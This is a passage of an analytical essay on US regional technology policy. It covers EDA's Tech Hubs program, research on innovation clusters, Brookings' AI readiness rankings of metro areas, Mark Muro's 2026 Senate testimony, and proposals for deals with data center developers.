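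Advocates of spreading the money also argue that it builds a broad political coalition, and the record since 2022 partly supports them. The Coons-Durbin bill, which would have created nine large centers, never passed. The Tech Hubs program has survived a change of administration and two White House requests to close the agency that runs it. Collins had a reason to defend the program because Maine had a hub. It would not have had one under the 2019 plan, which listed no Maine metro areas. Still, the coalition has provided at most 11% of the money it authorized, which is too little for the program to do what either side wants.

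### The case for leaving regions alone

Other critics doubt that the government should try to build technology centers at all, and Atkinson and colleagues responded to several of them. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa had called innovation clusters "modern-day snake oil." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that earlier attempts failed partly because government efforts alone do not draw people. Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School accepted a limited role for governments, which he said should cut taxes, fund research generously, stop punishing failed entrepreneurs, and "then get out of the way."

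Atkinson and colleagues replied to Wadhwa and Andreessen that few regional economists believe a government can create a cluster from nothing, and proposed building on places that already had strong universities and companies. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes success harder to credit to the program, because a region that is already nearly a technology center may become one without help.

Atkinson and colleagues disagree with Lerner less than it appears. He wanted heavy spending on research, which makes up most of their plan. They differ mainly over whether the government should choose where the research money goes, and over extras such as seed capital and specialized training. Atkinson and colleagues accused him of letting "ideology get in the way of pragmatic reality," but that accusation is little evidence that the extras work.

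The paper's best reply is historical. Boston's electronics industry grew on military research during and after World War II. Stanford and Berkeley received large federal grants, and defense contracts supported Silicon Valley for decades. North Carolina's Research Triangle took off after the Kennedy administration agreed to put a federal health institute there. These cases refute the idea that technology centers arise without government, but they don't show how often federal money produces one, because they are all successes. The paper leaves Memphis off its list of candidates, although by its figures Memphis received $740 million in federal research funding in 2017, nearly as much as St. Louis.

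The most serious objection comes from economists who think that clustering makes the whole country more productive. If engineers do better work in San Jose than in Akron, then drawing them to Akron makes the country less productive. Atkinson and colleagues answered that both too much and too little regional inequality probably harm growth, and that the leading centers have passed the point where high rents and traffic outweigh the gains from clustering. Their answer depends on whether the United States has more regional inequality than is best for growth, which needs to be measured.

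### Inventors, Kodak and the Tennessee Valley

The economist Enrico Moretti measured part of that curve in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021). He used US patents from 1971 to 2007 to follow about 110,000 inventors, and compared the output of the same person in clusters of different sizes. A cluster here means all the inventors in one field in one city. He found that patents per inventor rise with the size of the cluster raised to a power of about 0.07. Doubling the cluster therefore multiplies each inventor's output by:

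2^0.07 ≈ 1.05

A 5% gain is small for one inventor, but the differences between cities are large. Moretti estimated that the country would produce about 11% fewer patents if each field's inventors were spread evenly across cities.

He also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak's collapse roughly halved the local technology cluster after 1996. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak or in photography became about 20% less productive than inventors elsewhere. His national estimate implies a loss of only about 5%, so either Rochester was unusually dependent on Kodak or other local problems added to the loss.

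Moretti's results count against the new centers that Atkinson and colleagues propose, since they imply that an extra researcher will usually produce more patents in a leading center than in a new one. They count even more against spreading the money across many regions, because they also imply that the same researchers would produce more patents in ten new centers than in fifty. But nobody has proposed distributing inventors evenly, and patent counts don't measure housing costs, congestion or the value of work to people who stay where they are.

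The closest precedent for a very large regional program is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the federal government created in 1933 to build dams, power plants and other infrastructure in a poor part of the South. At its peak, the federal subsidy was worth about 10% of a typical household's income. In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (2014), Patrick Kline and Moretti compared the region with places where politicians had proposed similar authorities that Congress never approved. Farm employment rose in the Tennessee Valley and fell back after the subsidies ended, but manufacturing employment kept growing for decades, as the growth centers plan predicts for a region that gets past the threshold.

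The national result was less encouraging for place-based policy. Kline and Moretti estimated that losses in the places where the factories would otherwise have gone canceled out the productivity gains from having more factories close together in the valley. The TVA still paid for itself, because its dams and roads directly made manufacturers more productive. The study supports the claim that a large enough investment can have lasting effects, but gives much less support to the claim that moving an industry makes the whole country richer. Software and biotechnology may behave differently from mid-century factories.

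### What results could settle the dispute

It is too early to judge the Tech Hubs, because their projects last up to five years and the first awards date from mid-2024. The closest evidence comes from EDA's earlier competition, the Build Back Better Regional Challenge, whose grants end in spring 2027. Wink reports that 11 of its 21 coalitions built standing organizations and four won further federal awards. About half the coalitions therefore created something that might last, but these figures don't measure whether their regions gained jobs or companies.

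An evaluation could compare the 18 funded hubs with the 13 that EDA designated but did not fund. If the funded regions add technology jobs no faster than the unfunded ones, or add them only by taking them from other regions, critics of all such programs will have a strong case. The case for concentrating the money depends on larger grants producing disproportionately larger gains, and on growth continuing after the money stops. The case for spreading it depends on the first few million dollars each region receives doing the most good.

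The present awards provide little evidence about which of these possibilities is right. They range from $16 million to $51 million, so even the largest is about 1% of what the 2019 plan would have spent on a growth center each year. Ordinary swings in a metro area's employment could easily hide the effect of such a grant. EDA also chose the applicants it thought strongest, and those regions might have grown faster without the grants. If the hubs disappoint, ITIF can argue that the grants were too small, and rural advocates can argue that the money never reached most of the country.

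A better test would give a few hubs several times as much money as the rest. The law permits a first grant of up to $150 million, but with appropriations of $41 million a year, EDA would need more than three years to fund one grant of that size.

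## Brookings's AI maps, Muro's testimony and their use by states and cities

Brookings Metro began applying its argument about regions to AI in 2021, a year before the Tech Hubs law passed. It again argued, as it had in 2019, that digital industries concentrate in a few places, but it proposed a different remedy. The 2019 plan would have put very large sums into eight to ten metro areas, while the AI reports propose something for nearly every region.

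Brookings' *The geography of AI* sorted 384 metro areas by seven measures of AI research and business activity. The San Francisco Bay Area and 13 "early adopter" areas, including New York, Boston and Seattle, had over half of the country's AI activity. Brookings put the share at about two-thirds when it described the same study two years later. Brookings (2021) cautiously advised metro areas to assess their position "and then consider acting."

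The tone became more urgent after the release of ChatGPT. In *Building AI cities*, Muro, Jacobs and Liu (2023) found that six metro areas accounted for 47% of generative AI job postings over ten months. They asked Congress to fund the Tech Hubs program in full, as "a powerful model for building new AI centers," and to raise federal spending on AI research to $8 billion in 2024. But they also wanted more research, computing and training "in scores of promising regions," far more than eight to ten.

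### How Brookings measures AI readiness

*Mapping the AI economy* (2025), by Muro and Shriya Methkupally, a research assistant at Brookings Metro, is the fullest of these Brookings reports. They define "AI readiness" as how well prepared a metro area is to develop AI and benefit from it, and divide it into talent, innovation (research and the computing power it needs) and adoption by organizations. They scored metro areas on 14 measures of these three parts, then used cluster analysis, which groups similar cases, to sort 195 areas into six tiers. They looked at another 192 smaller areas separately.

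| Tier | Metro areas | Profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superstars | 2 | Far ahead on all three parts | San Francisco, San Jose |
| Star Hubs | 28 | Strong on all three | New York, Boston, Dallas |
| Emerging Centers | 14 | Strong on two | Madison, Pittsburgh, Nashville |
| Focused Movers | 29 | Strong on one | Knoxville, Cleveland, Albany |
| Nascent Adopters | 79 | Moderate on all three | Milwaukee, Memphis |
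| Others | 43 | Behind on several | |

Dallas-Fort Worth, which ranks 13th, shows what goes into a score. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report* gives these figures:

- **Talent:** 530,550 graduates in computer science, engineering and mathematics, 2,093 PhD students in related programs, and 7,838 workers who list AI skills in online profiles.
- **Innovation:** 49 papers at top AI conferences, 816 AI patents, five federal research contracts for AI, and 9.9 million credits for time on high-performance computers.
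- **Adoption:** 22,043 job postings that ask for AI skills, 344 AI start-ups and 137 venture capital deals. Generative AI could affect 36% of local jobs. Some 31% of firms keep files in digital form, 26% use cloud computing, and about 5% use AI.

Dallas is a Star Hub because it scored in the top quarter of metro areas on all three parts. The ranking doesn't depend only on the number of job postings. Philadelphia is one place below Dallas with 10,815 postings, half as many, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Over 10,000 Philly-area job listings required AI skills last year* (2025).

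The Inquirer also reports that postings requiring AI skills rose nationally from 3,780 in 2010 to 82,980 in 2025. The 2025 total can't have been counted the same way as the local figures, because Dallas and Philadelphia alone would make up 40% of it, and Axios' *How AI could bolster Charlotte* (2025) reports nearly 7,000 more in Charlotte. The national figures probably cover a single month.

### Whether AI activity is spreading

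The Bay Area has 13% of AI job postings but only 2.7% of metro employment. The Bay Area and the 28 Star Hubs together have 67% of the postings. BizTimes reports that the 79 Nascent Adopters have 11.2% of the postings and 18% of metro employment.

Muro and Methkupally nevertheless conclude that the generative AI boom is "beginning to widen the geography of AI activity," though they call the spread modest so far. They point partly to several metro areas far from the coasts that now rank in the top quarter on at least two of the three parts. Site Selection's *How AI is changing the future of work* names Pittsburgh, Detroit, Madison and Huntsville. Madison and Pittsburgh were candidates in the 2019 plan.

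Madison's move into the top quarter of metro areas is weaker evidence that the industry is spreading than it looks. A quarter of metro areas are always in the top quarter, so another place must have moved out. The leaders can change while the industry stays just as concentrated. The Bay Area's 13% share of postings also doesn't show that its lead has halved since the 2021 study, because that study's figure of about a quarter measured AI papers, patents and companies. A better test would compare the Bay Area's share of the same kind of posting in both years.

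### What job postings miss

Much of the debate relies on job postings because they are plentiful, recent and easy to sort by city. But "AI skills" covers very different jobs. Muro told the Inquirer that it could mean a researcher with a doctorate who develops a new model, or "somebody in marketing just using ChatGPT." A city with many jobs of the second kind has employers that use AI, but not much of an AI industry.

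A job posting also shows only that a company wants to hire, not that anyone holds the job. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses postings to measure demand for workers and counts current employment separately. A company that gives its existing staff a chatbot may not post any jobs. Remote jobs make the map even less accurate, because a posting can name one city while the worker lives in another.

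Another problem is that researchers estimate which jobs are "exposed" to generative AI by judging which tasks it could do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that such scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture." A metro area with many office workers can therefore score well on part of the adoption measure before its employers use any AI.

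Brookings included one direct measure, the share of firms that use AI, and it barely varies. The share averaged 4.1% among Nascent Adopters and 4.2% nationally, and was about 5% in Dallas. Nascent Adopters were slightly ahead of the nation in cloud computing. The wide gaps on the Brookings map therefore mostly reflect differences in AI development rather than use.

Those local figures were probably out of date when Brookings published them, since the Census Bureau's national figure rose from 4% in early 2023 to 8.7% by mid-2025, according to Dallas Innovates. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index combining surveys with usage data from AI companies. This index would track adoption by region far better than postings do.

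### The case that AI will spread by itself

Muro and his colleagues themselves raise the objection that government action may be unnecessary if firms in Milwaukee use AI about as often as firms elsewhere. New technologies usually start in a few places and spread as they mature, and generative AI is cheap, simple to use and doesn't require a local laboratory. Some people also think the clustering is useful because AI researchers do better work near one another. Moretti's findings on inventors support this view.

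Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven* responds by citing research by the economists Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They estimate that a new technology can take around 50 years to disperse fully, and that the places where it began keep the highest-skill jobs for decades. Brookings adds that early leads tend to become entrenched. It also cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that per-person use of its chatbot, Claude, differs widely between states. Use in Washington, D.C., was 3.82 times what its population would predict, while use in Mississippi was far below the predicted level.

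The 50-year estimate applies well to jobs but poorly to the use of tools, because Kalyani and colleagues studied where companies hire people to work with new technologies. Use of the tools can grow much faster. For example, the share of American businesses using AI more than doubled between early 2023 and mid-2025. The case for federal hubs therefore also depends on whether a region that only uses AI gains much less than one that also develops it. That may be true, since software made the Bay Area far richer than the cities that bought the software. But readiness scores aren't evidence of this until someone checks whether high-scoring regions later grow faster than similar regions with low scores.

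Muro, Jacobs and Liu also pointed to federal technology spending during the Space Race, which earned a return to society of more than 20% and permanently changed where high-tech work took place. A high return on research is a reason for Congress to spend more on it, but not a reason to spend the money in new places.

### Muro's Senate testimony

Muro made the argument to Congress on March 3, 2026, in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on science, manufacturing and competitiveness. (Brookings's summary, *How the U.S. can maintain its edge in AI* (2026), misprints the year as 2025.) He told the senators that the views were his own and not Brookings's. The hearing came more than three years after the Tech Hubs law, so it has no bearing on the law's origins.

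Muro (2026), in *Less Hype, More Help*, asked Congress to build a national "platform" for AI adoption with five parts:

- **Research:** Much more federal money, with a larger share for universities outside the leading centers. The government spent $3.32 billion on AI research in 2025, about a tenth of what a national commission had recommended for 2026.
- **Regional clusters:** Federal support for groups of AI companies and universities in promising regions.
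- **Talent:** Visa reform, AI literacy courses, and regional training networks led by employers.
- **Infrastructure:** Faster permits for clean power and better-planned data centers.
- **Worker security:** Retraining, wage insurance and temporary income support for people who lose work to AI.

Muro's request on clusters is the most relevant to Tech Hubs. He suggested that Congress and the administration "revamp" that program and NSF's Regional Innovation Engines so that new hubs and engines could be devoted entirely to AI. Each would build on an AI application suited to its region's industries. Several existing hubs and engines already use AI in other fields, such as farming.

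On infrastructure, Muro proposed a separate "AI tech hubs program" in which data center developers and the federal government would invest alongside universities and local companies. As an alternative, he suggested that Congress could pay for test sites on federal land that would bring together national laboratories, data centers and start-ups.

Muro's proposal is much less detailed than the 2019 plan. He did not specify the number of hubs, the budget or the rules for choosing winners, the three areas where the Tech Hubs program departed furthest from what Brookings had wanted. Funding is the most pressing of these gaps, because the 2026 Tech Hubs appropriation would pay for about two awards. AI hubs would therefore either take over the program or need new funds, which makes private investment from developers attractive.

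### Bargains with data center developers

A month before the hearing, *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) set out what regions might ask of developers. A typical data center brings a burst of construction work and then tax revenue, but few permanent jobs. Local officials often negotiate in secret and in a hurry because they fear the project will go elsewhere. Goetzel and colleagues think officials can now ask for more, because AI companies are competing for a limited number of large sites with good power connections.

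In the deal they recommend, a region speeds up its permits. In return, the developer gives computing time to local universities, joins research projects with local industry, or pays for training and start-up programs. They also propose a "community equity endowment," a fund to which investors and the developer would each contribute some of their shares in the project. If the project succeeded, residents would receive part of any windfall.

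The best examples that Goetzel and colleagues give are only partial ones. In Wisconsin, Microsoft is building data centers at Mount Pleasant and has helped open an AI laboratory for manufacturers in Milwaukee and a training academy at a technical college, but they acknowledge that nobody negotiated these projects as a single deal. New Jersey came closer to such a deal by passing a law that offers AI companies up to $250 million in tax credits in return for similar investments in the state's technology sector.

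The weak point is bargaining power, and the paper claims only "at least a sliver" of it. A county that demands free computing time can still lose the project to a neighbor that doesn't. A federal program could help by paying part of the cost, though it could also subsidize data centers that companies would have built anyway. ProMarket calls the economic impact of data centers "decidedly mixed."

Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give Brookings unrestricted donations. Microsoft also helped pay for the 2023 report. The funding is relevant because these companies would be partners in the proposed hubs, although the paper mostly asks them to give communities more than they do now.

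### What federal agencies have done since

NSF opened a competition for AI hubs 22 days after Muro testified, but these differ from the hubs he asked for. NSF's *TechAccess* (2026) offers up to 56 awards, one for each state, territory and the District of Columbia. Each hub will get $1 million a year for three years, with a possible fourth. It will write a state plan, keep a directory of AI training, and help small businesses and local governments set up AI tools. The program spreads its money evenly, and each hub's annual budget is a thousandth of the amount proposed for a growth center in 2019.

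The testimony is very unlikely to have prompted the program, because three other federal agencies had already agreed to take part and NSF had already supported a workshop to plan for AI readiness. SeedAI's *AI-Ready America Workshop Report* describes a two-day meeting of about 100 experts, held under the program's name. The shared phrase "AI readiness" is also weak evidence of a link, since NSF uses it for people's ability to understand and apply AI, while Brookings uses it for the strengths of a metro area.

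In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million program of state and regional hubs that will give more scientists and students access to computing power. The program is closer to what Muro requested on research. NSF presented it as a response to a July report by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser.

The Tech Hubs program has not shifted its focus to AI, and none of the six awards that EDA announced in July 2026 centers on it. The U.S. Senate's *Advancing Regional Quantum Hubs Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Marsha Blackburn introduced in March, proposes regional programs in a single technology, but that technology is quantum. Senator Young's office (2026) announced an AI bill with test sites at national laboratories, similar to those Muro suggested. The bill can't have taken the idea from his testimony, because the office announced it on February 26, five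 days before the hearing.

### Pennsylvania and other states

State legislators have asked Brookings for advice. On September 15, 2023, Muro and his colleague Robert Maxim appeared in Pittsburgh before the Pennsylvania Senate's Majority Policy Committee, at the invitation of its chairman. In *Commonwealth of innovation*, Muro (2023) described Pennsylvania as a state with excellent universities but weak results. Its universities ran the fourth-largest research enterprise in the country, but the state had cut its innovation programs by nearly two-thirds during the financial crisis and never rebuilt them. It spent $3.20 per person on turning research into products, compared with $17.80 in Ohio.

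Muro's main proposal was a state version of Tech Hubs. Groups led by universities would compete for three planning grants of $500,000, and two or three winners would then receive $30 million to $50 million each. The competition would cost between $61.5 million and $151.5 million. The winners' grants would be about the size of the larger awards EDA has since made. Muro called the grants "parallel to new programs at the federal level," so in this case the federal program shaped Brookings's advice to a state.

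The Henry L. Hillman Foundation paid for the report behind the testimony and for an earlier one in 2019, so the state invited the advice but did not commission it. The invitation shows that legislators thought Brookings worth hearing. To show that they followed its advice, a later budget would have to fund it, ideally through a competition of the same design.

The evidence of Brookings's influence is more suggestive in Louisville, Kentucky. In 2021, Alan Berube and Max Bouchet of Brookings wrote a study of how the city could become a center for AI and data jobs. A Louisville group then became a finalist in EDA's Build Back Better competition with a plan to train AI workers for health care. The plan resembles the study's advice, but Louisville already had a large health care industry and may have chosen the field without Brookings's help.

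The relationship was even closer in Indiana, where the Central Indiana Corporate Partnership, a group of business and university leaders, helped fund the 2023 report. The report presents the partnership's own AI project as a model. Brookings and the partnership could each have influenced the other, and praise for a funder's project is poor evidence that Brookings inspired it.

The 2025 tiers have drawn a lot of local press coverage because every metro area can look up its label. In Wisconsin, BizTimes reported that Madison was "emerging" and Milwaukee "nascent." In Tennessee, *Interregional 'AI compact' could help TN drive economy, prosperity* (Capps, 2025) covered the results for four cities and mentioned that Capps's publication had sent the report to the staff of the state's AI Advisory Council. The data center paper also drew local coverage in Virginia, where Cardinal News urged local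 governments to read it before signing anything.

Some of the places Brookings cites as examples had begun their AI efforts before it wrote about them. Methkupally told Work Shift that many of the local efforts she and Muro found dated from before 2022 and covered only the basics. She singled out Mississippi, which already had a statewide AI program and had trained more than 2,800 schoolteachers. Third Way's *No Free Ride* reports that the developers of an AI data center project in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, agreed to pay $20 million toward the city's economic development and sustainability programs. That is close to what Goetzel and colleagues recommend, but cities were making community benefit agreements with developers long before Brookings began writing about data centers.
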